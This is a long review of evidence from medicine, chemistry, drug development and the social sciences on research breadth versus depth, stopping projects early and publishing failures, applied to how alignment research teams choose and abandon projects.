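- How well do pilots predict the value of full projects? Those who favour quick tests need *r* to be well above 0.15 for two-week pilots, and their critics think it is close to zero for the problems that matter most. A team can't measure it from the projects it continued alone. It also has to finish some whose pilots looked bad.
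- How do returns grow with time? The case for depth needs projects to become more productive as they go on, or to yield nothing below some minimum length.
- How alike are the ideas, both within a team and between teams? A team that tests variants of one idea gets little from its extra pilots, and a field in which every team starts from the same assumptions can't rely on its size for variety.

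## Evidence from other sciences on breadth and persistence

Funders of medicine, chemistry and physics have chosen between breadth and depth for decades, and researchers have used their records to study the results. The findings are mainly about how returns grow with time and money, and what happens to scientists who change direction. Nobody randomly assigned the scientists to long grants or new subjects, so those who got them may already have differed from the rest. Most of the studies also measure success by citations, which are a poor guide to value in alignment research.

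### Support that tolerates early failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Its reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter a chosen gene in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH gave him the grant but urged him to drop that project. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and within four years he had strong evidence that it could work. He shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

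Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* and warn that it may be atypical. They studied whether scientists take more risks, and have more big successes, when their funder tolerates failure. A standard NIH grant paid for a specific project for three to five years, and the agency was unforgiving at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, funded "people, not projects", usually for five-year terms. It gave its investigators detailed feedback, and those it dropped kept their funding for two more years. Its first review was lenient. A scientist's output in the first term had no measurable effect on renewal, while output in the second term had a clear one. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% at the second.

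The study followed 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and compared them with 393 life scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still depended on ordinary grants. The economists removed people with no plausible counterpart in the other group, leaving 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators, and measured how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

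| Papers published | Estimated effect of an HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Top 25% by citations | +31% |
| Top 5% | +55% |
| Top 1% | +97% |

The size of the effect depends on the method. A plain before-and-after comparison without the weighting gives a 44% gain in top-1% papers. But every method the economists tried gave a positive effect, and the gain was largest among the most cited papers.

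They also counted flops, meaning papers that did worse relative to others from the same year than anything the scientist had published before. HHMI investigators had about 35% more of these, which the economists interpret as a sign of riskier choices. Much of the increase came from publishing more papers. Under one of the weighting methods, total output rose by 26% and flops by 31%, so flops were a slightly larger share of output. The investigators' topics are better evidence of exploration. Their papers used newer keywords, and a smaller share of those keywords had appeared in their own earlier work (8.5% on average, against 10.4% for the prize winners).

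The study's main weakness is that HHMI's juries may have chosen scientists who were about to do remarkable work anyway. Candidates could not apply and had to be nominated by their universities, so it is less likely that adventurous scientists selected themselves. HHMI also provided money, time, freedom and expert advice together, so the study cannot show which of them mattered.

For the first three years the two groups performed about equally. They diverged only four or five years after the appointments, which fits the claim that some work pays off late. But the study does not support holding a scientist to one project for five years. HHMI encouraged its investigators to abandon approaches that were not working, and they moved further from their old topics than the prize winners did. The same terms would require patience from a funder of alignment research, but the researcher could still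 run two-week pilots throughout the five years.

### Many small grants or a few large ones

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian university researchers who won operating grants in 2002. They assumed that a researcher's impact is proportional to funding raised to some power *b*, and estimated *b* from the data. If *b* is 1, a researcher with twice the money has twice the impact. If it is below 1, returns diminish, and a funder gets more in total by dividing the money among more people. Their estimates of *b* imply these differences for a researcher with twice as large a grant:

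| Measure | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | +32% | +79% | +31% |
| Citations of those papers | +69% | +120% | +66% |
| Citations of the best-cited paper | +48% | +73% | +49% |
| Number of highly cited papers | +16% | +16% | +35% |

Constant returns would mean +100% in every cell. Most figures are well below that, but they are rough. For total citations, none of the three fields differed reliably from constant returns. In chemistry, the count of highly cited papers was the only measure that did. Grant size explained at most 28% of the variation among researchers.

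Because researchers with equal grants varied so much, funding two of them had a further advantage over giving one a double grant. On average, the best paper from a researcher with a double grant had 58% more citations than the best paper from an ordinary grantee, but 14% fewer than the best paper from a pair of ordinary grantees. Choosing the best of several pilots helps for the same reason.

Fortin and Currie conclude that each grantee is a kind of experiment and that a funder should support as many as it can. However, their own data give a funder some reason to favour better researchers, because researchers differed in lasting ways. The best predictor of a researcher's impact in 2007–2010 was the same researcher's impact in 2003–2006, regardless of how the grant had changed in between. The data don't support giving better researchers larger grants, since researchers whose grants grew did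 not, on average, have more impact afterwards.

Small grants also did well in Japan. Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, examined 182,810 life-science and medical grants that began between 1991 and 2013. They counted "emerging keywords", the 5% of indexing terms whose use was growing fastest in a given year. This measure suits the study of exploration better than citations do, because new topics often take years to attract citations. Researchers with larger grants generally used more emerging keywords, but their output did not rise in proportion to the money. Grants below 5 million yen, roughly $45,000 at the exchange rates of the period, produced the most emerging keywords per yen. Ohniwa and colleagues also counted terms that became at least ten times as common within a decade, and found that the number per researcher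 fell once grants exceeded 50 million yen.

Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019) screened 3,567 articles for *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* and reviewed 92 closely. Nineteen of the 92 compared grant size with scientific performance. Seventeen of those found that larger grants had no effect, a negative effect, or returns that levelled off or diminished above some size. The other two found a benefit but did not check whether it weakened as grants grew. The size at which returns began to diminish varied widely. At one NIH institute, laboratories gained only modestly from funding above about $250,000 to $300,000, while at another, returns for basic research diminished only above about $4.5 million per grant. Aagaard and colleagues add that grants can also be too small, and that most of the evidence comes from North America and from biomedicine.

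The Canadian and Japanese studies both credit a researcher's entire output to the grant, which makes small grants look more productive than they are. A professor with a very small grant may have other money, and would have published something even without a grant. Ohniwa and colleagues also counted only the lead researcher's papers, although larger grants tend to support more people.

Neither country's grants paid the lead researcher's salary, which matters a great deal for alignment research, where a funder often pays for everything. If a researcher earns $100,000 and has a $30,000 grant, doubling the grant raises the total cost by only 23%. The expected gain from doubling is larger than 23% on every measure in the Canadian table except highly cited papers in biology and chemistry. For a funder who also pays the salary, the same data could therefore favour giving each researcher more support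 over hiring more researchers.

There is also some evidence that research groups have a minimum useful size. Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær (2016), in *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, report that earlier studies generally found a critical mass of about five to eight people and no conclusive evidence of economies of scale. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* sets out the case for larger concentrations, which can pay for telescopes, supercomputers and databases that many scientists share. Kitcher's model, in which a method yields little until enough people use it, is more plausible with a threshold of five to eight people than with one of fifty. A small threshold would allow a field of a few hundred people to support many approaches.

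The success of HHMI, which gave generous support to a few scientists, can be consistent with these results because Azoulay and colleagues measured output per scientist, while the studies of grant size mostly measure output per dollar. Suppose long, generous support doubles a laboratory's costs and raises its output of top-5% papers by 55%. The scientist produces many more of these papers, but each one costs 29% more. Azoulay and colleagues note that HHMI investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. Output per person matters more if alignment research is short of capable people, and output per dollar matters more if it is short of money.

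A funder can also set a grant's size separately from its terms, for example by giving a modest sum over five years without demanding results in the first two. None of these studies tested that combination, although it would be consistent with both sets of findings.

### The price of changing subject

Dropping a project wastes little if the next one uses the same skills. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill and colleagues (2025) used millions of papers and patents to measure how the impact of scientists' and inventors' work changes as they move further from what they did before. They scored each paper by comparing the journals it cited with those its author had cited before. Of the papers closest to the author's earlier work, 7.4% reached the top 5% by citations, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades.

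Researchers who change subject may do so because their old work was going badly, which would make changing look worse than it is. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at sudden events that pushed researchers out of an area or drew them into a new one, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and found a penalty there too. An anonymous evaluator (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, praised the data in an earlier version of the paper but thought the paper had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The evaluator also suggested the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences might explain part of the result. For example, if work in a new area takes longer to attract readers, early citations will understate its value.

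The penalty also applies to people with no established reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes outside their previous discipline were less likely to get in, though a recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline appeared to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. Alignment research recruits many people from other disciplines, and these findings are a reason to expect them to start slowly and to pair them with someone who already knows the field.

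By contrast, *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) followed machine learning researchers through the spread of deep learning after 2013 and found that those who stayed closer to their earlier topics published more, but their work had less impact. This loss of impact accumulated over the decade, and it remained when the analysis accounted for topic popularity and used other measures of persistence. The study makes no claim about how much change of topic is best for any individual. Some researchers would have gained less than others from changing topics, so those who stayed may have been right to.

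Averages over a whole field also hide the role of the people who started the change. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had worked on neural networks for decades before most of their colleagues took an interest. Their persistence let others do well by switching. A researcher in 2005 could not have known that neural networks would succeed over some rival method. That is an argument for having a few people persist with each of several methods.

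The pivot penalty and the persistence result can both be true because they concern topic changes of different sizes. Hill and colleagues found the worst results among researchers who abandoned nearly all the literature they knew. A machine-learning researcher who took up neural networks in 2014 kept the same mathematics, the same programming skills and mostly the same conferences, and the rest of the field was moving too. The HHMI investigators also had an established laboratory and expert advice when they changed topics. Changing direction appears to harm researchers' work more when they give up more expertise, and to help it more when the old topic is becoming less important.

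By that standard, most of the changes that alignment teams argue about are small pivots. A team that switches from sparse autoencoders to training data still uses the same models and much of the same code, so the switch would barely count as a pivot on Hill and colleagues' measure. The pivot penalty is therefore weak evidence against dropping a pilot after two weeks. It is more relevant to moves between, say, experiments on language models and the mathematical theory of agents.

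Varied experience may make such moves easier. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) tracked 2,094 high-energy physicists from 2000 to 2019 and found that those with more diverse knowledge and contacts changed their research areas more. It recommends diverse portfolios when the future is uncertain. However, this finding does not show whether the physicists did better work as a result of changing areas.

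### Exploring first, then concentrating

Many creative careers include a hot streak, a period in which someone produces several works well above their usual standard. Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, studied what came before these periods in the careers of about 2,100 artists, 4,300 film directors and 20,000 scientists. They used machine learning to measure how varied each person's work was at different times, classifying images by style, films by features such as plot and cast, and papers by topic.

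People tended to work on an unusually wide range of things before a hot streak and on a narrower range once it began. The start of a hot streak was associated with exploration followed by focus, but had little association with either one alone.

This is the best evidence in these literatures for combining breadth and depth in one career. The order also matches the worked model, where a team runs several pilots and then commits. The main weakness is that concentration could be a result of success as well as a cause, since a scientist whose first paper on a topic is received enthusiastically has a good reason to write more on it. The pattern held when Liu and colleagues tested several other explanations, but they studied finished careers, in which nobody had assigned scientists when to explore.

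The study also doesn't show how long to explore. Its phases lasted for several works, which in science usually means years, while an alignment team might try eight ideas in a month. Nor does it show how to recognize the right time to concentrate, and many people explore, then concentrate on something that turns out to be ordinary.

### Safe choices and small teams

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013; journal version 2015) offers a possible reason why more scientists don't attempt risky projects. It analysed millions of biomedical abstracts to map which chemicals scientists had already studied together, then checked whether each new paper stayed with known connections or made new ones. Most papers stayed with known chemicals and relationships, and the mix of strategies changed little over time. A paper that introduced something new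 was more likely to become highly cited, but not by enough to make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish. Prizewinners' records suggested that scientists who take these risks are gambling on extraordinary success.

The estimate of risk is the weak point, because abstracts record only the attempts that led to papers and the failures have to be inferred. The result also describes what is good for a career, which may be bad for the field. *Evolution of semantic networks in biomedical texts* (2018) summarises related work by Rzhetsky and colleagues, who found that concentrating on well-studied chemicals suits a scientist who needs steady output, but that the community would make discoveries more efficiently if scientists linked chemicals far apart in the existing network.

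*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) uses an economic model to explain why funders find it hard to get scientists to take more risks. A funder cannot see how hard a researcher worked or how risky the project was, so it cannot tell whether a failed project was a worthwhile gamble or the result of idleness. Researchers who are rewarded only for success work hard but avoid risk. Paying them regardless of results protects those who take risks, but also those who do little work.

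An alignment team has an advantage here over a distant funder. A manager who reads a researcher's notes every day can see when a failed project was a reasonable idea tested with careful experiments, and can excuse the failure. HHMI's expert reviews may have done something similar from further away. A twelve-week fellowship that ends with job applications is closer to the situation in the model, and its fellows have good reason to choose projects that are certain to produce a paper.

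AI tools may strengthen the preference for safe topics. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a January 2026 study by James Evans and colleagues, who examined 41 million papers and identified those whose authors had used AI. Researchers who used AI published more than three times as many papers as others and advanced faster, but the tools favoured established fields over new ideas. Productive researchers may have adopted AI sooner, so the tools may not have caused the whole difference in output.

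Team size is a separate question from the number of projects, but a laboratory with 30 people has to settle both when it decides whether to form three teams or ten. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, followed citations among 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Their disruption index is

*D* = (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*)

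where *a* is the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the references. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, *D* is 0.4. A high value suggests that the paper replaced what came before it, and a negative value that it developed existing work.

Small teams, especially those of three or fewer, scored higher on disruption. Single authors were 72% more likely than teams of five to write a highly disruptive paper, though no more likely to write a highly cited one. Small teams also drew on older and less popular ideas, and large teams often developed what small ones had found. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology* therefore argues for supporting both small and large teams.

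Researchers still disagree about the index. Critics said that it depends mechanically on how many references a paper has, and that a corrected version reverses the result, making large teams more disruptive. In October 2026, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the corrected version misclassifies developmental work as disruptive and introduces the problem it was meant to solve. They found that larger teams were still more likely to produce strongly developmental papers after controlling for the length of reference lists. Lingfei Wu was also an author of the original finding. Even if the defence is right, it shows only that small and large teams tend to do different kinds of work, not that team size causes the difference or that either size is more valuable.

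### How far this applies to alignment research

Machine learning after 2013 is the closest match to alignment research, because experiments were quick and the systems under study kept changing. If the persistence result applies, alignment researchers should be most willing to leave a topic when a new generation of models has changed what matters. This is close to Perez's advice to try each new capability as it arrives. But that study measured impact by citations during a boom, and citations in alignment research partly reflect commercial usefulness.

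The HHMI result depends on long timescales and an unusual group of scientists. HHMI chose people who already ran their own laboratories and had usually published a major success, and Azoulay and colleagues warn that the effect may not extend to others. The result is some evidence for giving freedom to a handful of experienced alignment researchers, but very little evidence for giving five years of funding to someone who has just finished a fellowship.

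Whether alignment researchers would also wait four or five years for the benefit depends on what caused the delay. If it came from slow laboratory work, such as changing to a different experimental animal, researchers who can finish an experiment overnight should see the benefit much sooner. If it came from the time needed to find a good question, faster experiments would help less. Azoulay and colleagues asked eight investigators about the delay. Some had waited until their first renewal to branch out, while others had been impatient to start. For someone who expects powerful AI within three years, the benefit would come soon enough only if laboratory work caused most of the delay.

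The studies of grant size are least useful for deciding how large alignment grants should be. An alignment project may require salaries, a great deal of computing, or access to a model that its developer has not released, and a funder can't scale all of these down together. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), which summarizes Wu and colleagues' work for astronomers, says that small teams need access to telescopes in the way that start-ups need investors. Small alignment teams similarly need access to capable models, and dividing a budget into smaller grants will not provide it. The advantage of backing several people whose results are hard to predict should also apply to alignment, because it follows from uncertainty, which is greater in alignment than in Canadian ecology.

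Unlike the other findings, the one about hot streaks held under three very different measures of success. Liu and colleagues judged artists by auction prices, directors by viewers' ratings, and scientists by citations. That makes the pattern more likely to hold in a field that hasn't agreed on a measure. All three measures still depend on other people recognising good work, and so did HHMI's patience. Its panels could excuse five quiet years because at the second review they could look at a scientist's five best papers and tell whether they had changed the field. An alignment funder could copy the leniency of the first review fairly easily, but it would have much more trouble making that judgement at the second.

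## Evidence on stopping early and recording failures

A team that plans to try twenty ideas a year has to end most of them, and other teams benefit from the failures only if they hear what went wrong. But the people running a project usually want it to continue, and once they have dropped it, they would rather start another than write up the old one. Most of the evidence on stopping comes from drug companies, which test products in fixed stages and decide after each one whether to pay for the next. The evidence on recording failures comes mainly from the social sciences.

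### Firms with only one drug

*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002. Phase I trials test whether a drug is safe, Phase II trials give a first idea of whether it works, and Phase III trials are much larger. By one estimate, the average trial cost $15 million in Phase I, $24 million in Phase II and $86 million in Phase III.

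The two economists expected small firms to continue too often after Phase I. Let *p* be the chance that Phase II succeeds, *X* the payoff if it does, *I* the cost of the trial and *A* the value of the drug if the firm stops now. The firm should continue if

*pX* − *I* ≥ *A*

A manager whose job or expertise depends on this drug gets a personal benefit *b* from continuing, and so continues if *pX* − *I* + *b* ≥ *A*. In a made-up example where *X* is $200 million, *I* is $25 million and *A* is $5 million, the firm should continue only if the chance of success is at least 15%. If *b* is $10 million, the manager will continue at 10%. A senior manager at a large company may also enjoy having drugs in trials, but has no reason to favour one over another.

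The study counted a firm as small if its yearly revenue was $30 million or less. These firms typically had one or two drugs in development and none on the market. The last row of this table is derived from the other figures.

| | Large firms | Small firms with under $30 million in cash | Small firms with more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that entered Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 63 (45.3%) | 28 (50.9%) | 31 (75.6%) |
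| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 22 (34.9%) | 7 (25.0%) | 1 (3.2%) |
| Share of all Phase I drugs that got to Phase III this way | 15.8% | 12.7% | 2.4% |

Small firms took a larger share of their drugs into Phase II than large firms did, and the drugs did worse there. Tumours shrank in about 6% of their patients, compared with 12% of the large firms' patients. Small firms with plenty of cash were the most eager to continue and had the worst results. Most of the small firms' drugs had a large company as a partner, but this made very little difference to how often the small firms went ahead.

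Guedj and Scharfstein found no sign that the small firms were taking sensible risks for larger payoffs. The small firms' drugs were about as novel as the large firms' and aimed at markets of similar size, and the seven that small firms eventually launched sold less.

In the last row of the table, 15.8% of large firms' original drugs reached Phase III, compared with 8.3% for all small firms together. If small firms had started with equally good drugs and merely continued with too many of them, the extra weak ones would have dropped out after Phase II, and the two shares would have been about the same. So the small firms probably also started with weaker drugs, ran their trials less well, or struggled to pay for Phase III. Guedj and Scharfstein accounted for the Phase I results, but a trial with fewer than 30 patients provides little evidence of how well a drug works. The study is good evidence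 that people with one project are reluctant to end it, but it doesn't show how much of the small firms' poor record that reluctance explains.

A fellow with a single alignment project and job applications due at the end of the programme is in much the same position as these managers. Keeping other possible projects in mind, as Perez does, gives a researcher something to move to, as a large company's list of drugs does for its managers. A well-funded team working on one idea should probably worry more than a poorly funded one, since nothing forces it to stop.

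### Managers who can change a grant

Most public funders leave a project alone once they have awarded the money. ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, lets its staff end a project or change its budget or timeline. Using the agency's internal data, Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that staff often change projects, especially their timelines, and respond more to poor performance than to strong performance. A timeline change can be an extension or a cut, so frequent changes don't necessarily mean that the agency ends many projects.

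Projects that staff had shortened or cut were less likely to produce results in the short term than others that ended up about the same size. For example, a project cut from three years to two would tend to produce less than one planned for two years from the start. Staff may have correctly identified the weak projects, but some of the shortfall may also come from the cut itself, because a team that loses its third year loses whatever it had planned to finish then. To tell these explanations apart, the agency would have to leave some struggling projects alone and see what they produced.

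Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management, combined with a willingness to take large risks at the start, can make this kind of funding more productive. In *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the National Academies also considered active management important to the agency, along with a capable director and programme directors with real authority, but added that these features don't ensure success. A second National Academies review will look at active management again.

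Alignment funders could copy the combination without much difficulty, provided that they employ people who can judge a struggling project from its details.

### A unit built to find out quickly

The drug company Eli Lilly set up a unit called Chorus in 2001 to find out cheaply whether a new drug was likely to work. According to Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008), Chorus's 24 staff designed small experiments to settle the most doubtful questions about a drug and paid outside firms to do most of the work. The unit rewarded staff for resolving uncertainty, whatever the answer. None of them could follow a drug into later development, so they had less reason to hope it would advance.

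By the end of 2007, Chorus had taken on 19 drugs and finished work on seven, recommending four for full development and advising Lilly to stop the other three. It worked almost twice as fast as Lilly's usual process, at less than a third of the cost. Lilly later reported positive results for six of 17 drugs. According to Pharmafile, Lilly claimed that Chorus made decisions about a year earlier than the industry's usual model and at about half the cost. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, a review of the industry, put Chorus's productivity at 3 to 10 times that of Lilly's traditional approach.

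*A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015) also describes substantial savings in time and cost. The estimates all favour Chorus, but the size of its advantage depends on what it is compared with. Harvard Business Review estimates that about 20% of drugs normally get through early development. Chorus had positive results for six of 17 drugs, or 35%, but with so few drugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 62%.

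Lilly didn't assign drugs to Chorus at random either. *Open innovation and external sources of innovation* explains that Lilly considered Chorus better suited to drugs with higher technical risks and less evidence behind their biological targets. Chorus also differed from the rest of Lilly in its staffing, its use of contractors and its freedom from the company's usual procedures, any of which could have saved money. Some of the costs Chorus avoided were only postponed. It could test a drug made by a crude process, but if the drug worked, Lilly would still have to develop a better process, and waiting to do so might delay the launch.

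Another case in Harvard Business Review describes stopping rules that didn't work. A chemicals company introduced staged decisions, rigorous reviews and strict timelines, but its failure rate didn't improve, because skilled advocates always found the numbers they needed to get their projects through. Productivity rose only after the company began recruiting more sceptical people for the early stages. The magazine gives neither the company's name nor any figures, so this is an anecdote. But alignment teams could easily have the same problem, because a researcher who likes an idea and has to find a proxy task for it by Friday will often find one.

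Chorus's solution was to separate the people who test an idea from those who work on it afterwards. In research, this often means handing the project to someone who understands it less well than the person who ran the pilot. A simpler version would be to have a colleague with no stake in the project write the stopping rule beforehand and read the results.

Harvard Business Review recommends a separate early stage when most projects fail and the early stage costs between a fiftieth and a fifth as much as the later one. A two-week pilot before a 50-week project takes a twenty-fifth as long, which is well within that range. According to the magazine, early screening does little for ordinary software, where most projects succeed. Screening would also add little to an alignment project that mainly involves building a tool.

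### AstraZeneca before and after

The drug company AstraZeneca changed its methods in 2011 after several years of poor results. It began to judge each drug on its biological target, whether it reaches the right tissue, its safety, the choice of patients and its commercial prospects. The share of drugs chosen for development that made it through Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

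This is a large change, but tighter selection was only one of its possible causes. Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Six decades of evidence*, point out that AstraZeneca also changed how it modelled drugs' behaviour in the body, used biological markers, selected patients and assessed safety. Their point concerns animal testing, but it also applies to early stopping. A company that chooses better drugs and designs better trials will have a higher success rate even if it ends weak projects no earlier.

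Other companies were improving as well. Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues (2020), in *The endless frontier?*, examined more than 50,000 drug projects and found that failure rates had fallen at every stage of clinical research in recent years, though the fall in Phase III was not statistically significant. Companies were also quicker to identify the projects they should drop. AstraZeneca's improvement was probably partly a recovery from an unusually bad period, since its success rate in 2005–2010 was below the industry average. Companies tend to overhaul their methods after bad years, when results tend to improve anyway.

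A success rate also doesn't show how many drugs a company tries. Four successes from 100 drugs and nearly four from 20 yield about the same number of medicines, though testing only 20 would save a great deal of money. A company can also raise its rate more easily by sticking to familiar science. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) noted that AstraZeneca's figures covered well-established targets and conventional drug types, and that novel biology would be a more informative test. If an alignment team reported that the share of its pilots leading to papers had risen from 4% to 19%, a funder should ask whether the team had started choosing easier questions.

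### Dropping a good idea after one bad test

Chorus also revived a drug that Lilly had abandoned before testing it in people. The drug, which Harvard Business Review calls 4AB, was a treatment for neurological disorders, and Lilly had dropped it because similar drugs had affected patients' vision. Chorus found a way to measure whether 4AB was working and ran several small trials. The drug caused no visual problems and looked likely to help, and by 2008 it was in late Phase II trials. The magazine contrasts it with X32, a treatment for psychosis that Lilly held on to for five years, even after brain scans suggested that very little of the drug reached the brain. Chorus needed seven months to show that X32 had no benefit.

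Another case from Lilly is the cancer drug Alimta. *Business growth*, an opinion column in Inside INdiana Business, retells the story from a book by the Harvard professor Amy Edmondson. The drug failed at first, but the team re-examined the trial data and found that it had worked for some patients and was less effective in those short of folic acid. Alimta later became a very successful product. Both Lilly stories are about drugs that were rescued, and drugs that fail a second test are less likely to be written about, so neither story can show how often a failed drug deserves another chance.

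A small calculation gives some idea of when a second test is worthwhile. Suppose that 20 of a team's 100 ideas are good, and that 60% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones pass a pilot.

| | Good ideas | Bad ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the pilot | 12 | 8 |
| Fail the pilot | 8 | 72 |

The team drops 80 ideas, eight of which are good. If it ran a second, independent pilot on each of the 80, it would recover about five of the good ones, or 6 for every 100 pilots. Pilots on new ideas would find 12 good ones for every 100. So a team with plenty of new ideas should usually move on after one failure, even though it knows it will lose good ideas.

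The case for revisiting a dropped idea is stronger when the team has a particular reason to distrust the test. Lilly had never tested 4AB itself for visual problems, and the Alimta team could see in its data which patients had responded. A second pilot is useless if it repeats the first one's mistake. In this example, it would fail the same eight good ideas again. Asking why an experiment failed, as Steinhardt does, therefore helps a team decide which dropped ideas to revisit, and it takes much less time than repeating every pilot.

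Teams can also measure how often they drop good ideas by picking a few dropped ideas at random each year and giving them to someone else to test properly. If none turned out well after several years, the team would have good evidence that its stopping rule wasn't too strict. Drug companies rarely do this because every trial costs millions, but for an alignment team it might take a month of one person's time each year.

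### Results that stay in the drawer

Researchers have long suspected that scientists publish their successes but not their failures. Measuring this requires a record of unpublished studies. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) traced what happened to 221 survey experiments run by a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. The programme runs experiments for social scientists whose proposals have passed peer review, and it keeps a record of every experiment, including the unsuccessful ones.

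Scientists published about 62% of the experiments that strongly supported their hypotheses, but only 21% of those that found no effect. Most of the difference arose before any journal was involved, because researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, compared with 4% of the strong ones. Of the results that were written up, about 60% of the null ones and 64% of the strong ones were published. Many researchers said they didn't write up null results, even interesting ones, because they saw no prospect of publishing them. They may have been too pessimistic, though the null results that were written up were perhaps more interesting than the rest.

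If this holds in other fields, making negative results quicker to write up would help more than a new journal for them. An alignment researcher who can post a two-page note doesn't need a journal to accept it, but still has to spend an afternoon writing up an idea that no longer excites them.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which journals accept or reject based on the question and method before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers, but in only 44% of 71 registered reports. Some of this gap comes from differences in the hypotheses tested. More than half of the registered reports were attempts to repeat earlier studies, and people often choose to repeat findings they doubt. Scientists may also prefer this format for risky hypotheses. But only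 about half of the registered reports that tested new ideas had positive results, so ordinary papers almost certainly leave out or reinterpret many failures.

A stopping rule resembles a registered report in that the team says in advance what would count as failure. Publishing the rule would make it harder for the team to present a disappointing pilot as a success at something else.

Rzhetsky and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing Experiments to Accelerate Collective Discovery*, tried to estimate what science as a whole would gain from publishing failures. They used millions of papers and patents to build a network of chemicals, where each link is a relationship someone has discovered. They inferred how scientists choose which links to test, then simulated thousands of other strategies on part of the network and compared how efficiently each discovered the rest. Publishing failed experiments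 and taking more risks would both have sped up discovery substantially.

This result applies best where a failure largely settles a question. If two chemicals don't interact, nobody needs to test that pair again, but a failed alignment pilot usually leaves more doubt. In the example of 100 ideas, a team that unknowingly repeats another team's failed pilot still has half the usual chance of finding a good idea. A published record of the failure would therefore save the field only about half of the resources used in the repeated pilot. A record can also do harm if readers trust it too much. Lilly, for example, gave up 4AB because of what had happened to other drugs.

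### Notes in the manner of a lab meeting

Alignment teams partly address this problem by publishing informal research updates. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind published a set of short notes in 2024, when it was working mainly on sparse autoencoders. The notes covered first steps on larger projects, small investigations, replications and negative results, none of which yet met the team's standard for a paper. The team tried to state its confidence in each result and expected some to be wrong. It asked readers to treat the notes like ideas a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

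The notes record several findings that would probably never have become papers. For example, the team had hoped to study sparse autoencoders on very simple models whose workings it already knew, and tried two kinds. It had a series of problems preparing one kind, and came to think this might be very difficult to do without changing how the model worked. The other kind was too simple to reveal anything about real language models. Another group with the same idea could read this in five minutes and avoid some of the trouble, or see what the team hadn't tried.

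Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) make the same request about lab meetings. The updates contain early work that the interpretability team expects to develop, along with minor points that will probably never become papers. In the May 2026 update, researchers asked a model to predict which of several similar-looking components inside another model would change that model's answer to a question. They tested ten groups of components and scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5. Giving the predicting model extra information about each component's connections improved the score from 0.446 to 0.355. The researchers described the problem as far from solved. A result this small and tentative could easily have gone unreported if the field published only finished papers.

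But the new method still helped. A new method also helped in the main June result, where a different kind of sparse autoencoder gave better overall descriptions of a conversation but was worse at telling one passage from another. The notes include weak successes and mixed results more reliably than outright failures. The June update mentions that the team had tried other ways around the same difficulty "with varying degrees of success", and gives one example. It doesn't explain which of the others failed or why, details someone would have asked for at a real lab meeting.

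The updates also seldom mention how long a team spent on an idea, how many versions it tried or why it stopped. Readers need this information to judge how strongly a failure counts against an idea. Outsiders also can't tell what share of a team's failures the notes include. Franco and her colleagues could measure the missing studies only because the survey programme had a complete list of its experiments. Alignment teams don't usually publish such a list, though AI agents that log every run could make one much easier to produce. According to Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks*, the National Academies panel that reviewed ARPA-E similarly recommended that the agency compile the lessons from all its projects, including the ones it had ended.

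Other researchers have used these notes. Google DeepMind's team credited Anthropic's monthly updates as the inspiration for its own, and it tested ideas from two of them. Anthropic's January update described a technique for reviving components of a sparse autoencoder that have stopped responding to anything. The team found that it worked less well than the existing method, modified it until the two were about equal, and saw no compelling reason to switch. It also tried some of the improvements listed in the February update and adopted only one setting. A third group reading both sets of notes would have learned within months that these ideas were less useful than they first appeared. Exchanges like this one take place outside papers, so the small study that found no independent replications cited in ten alignment papers would have missed them.

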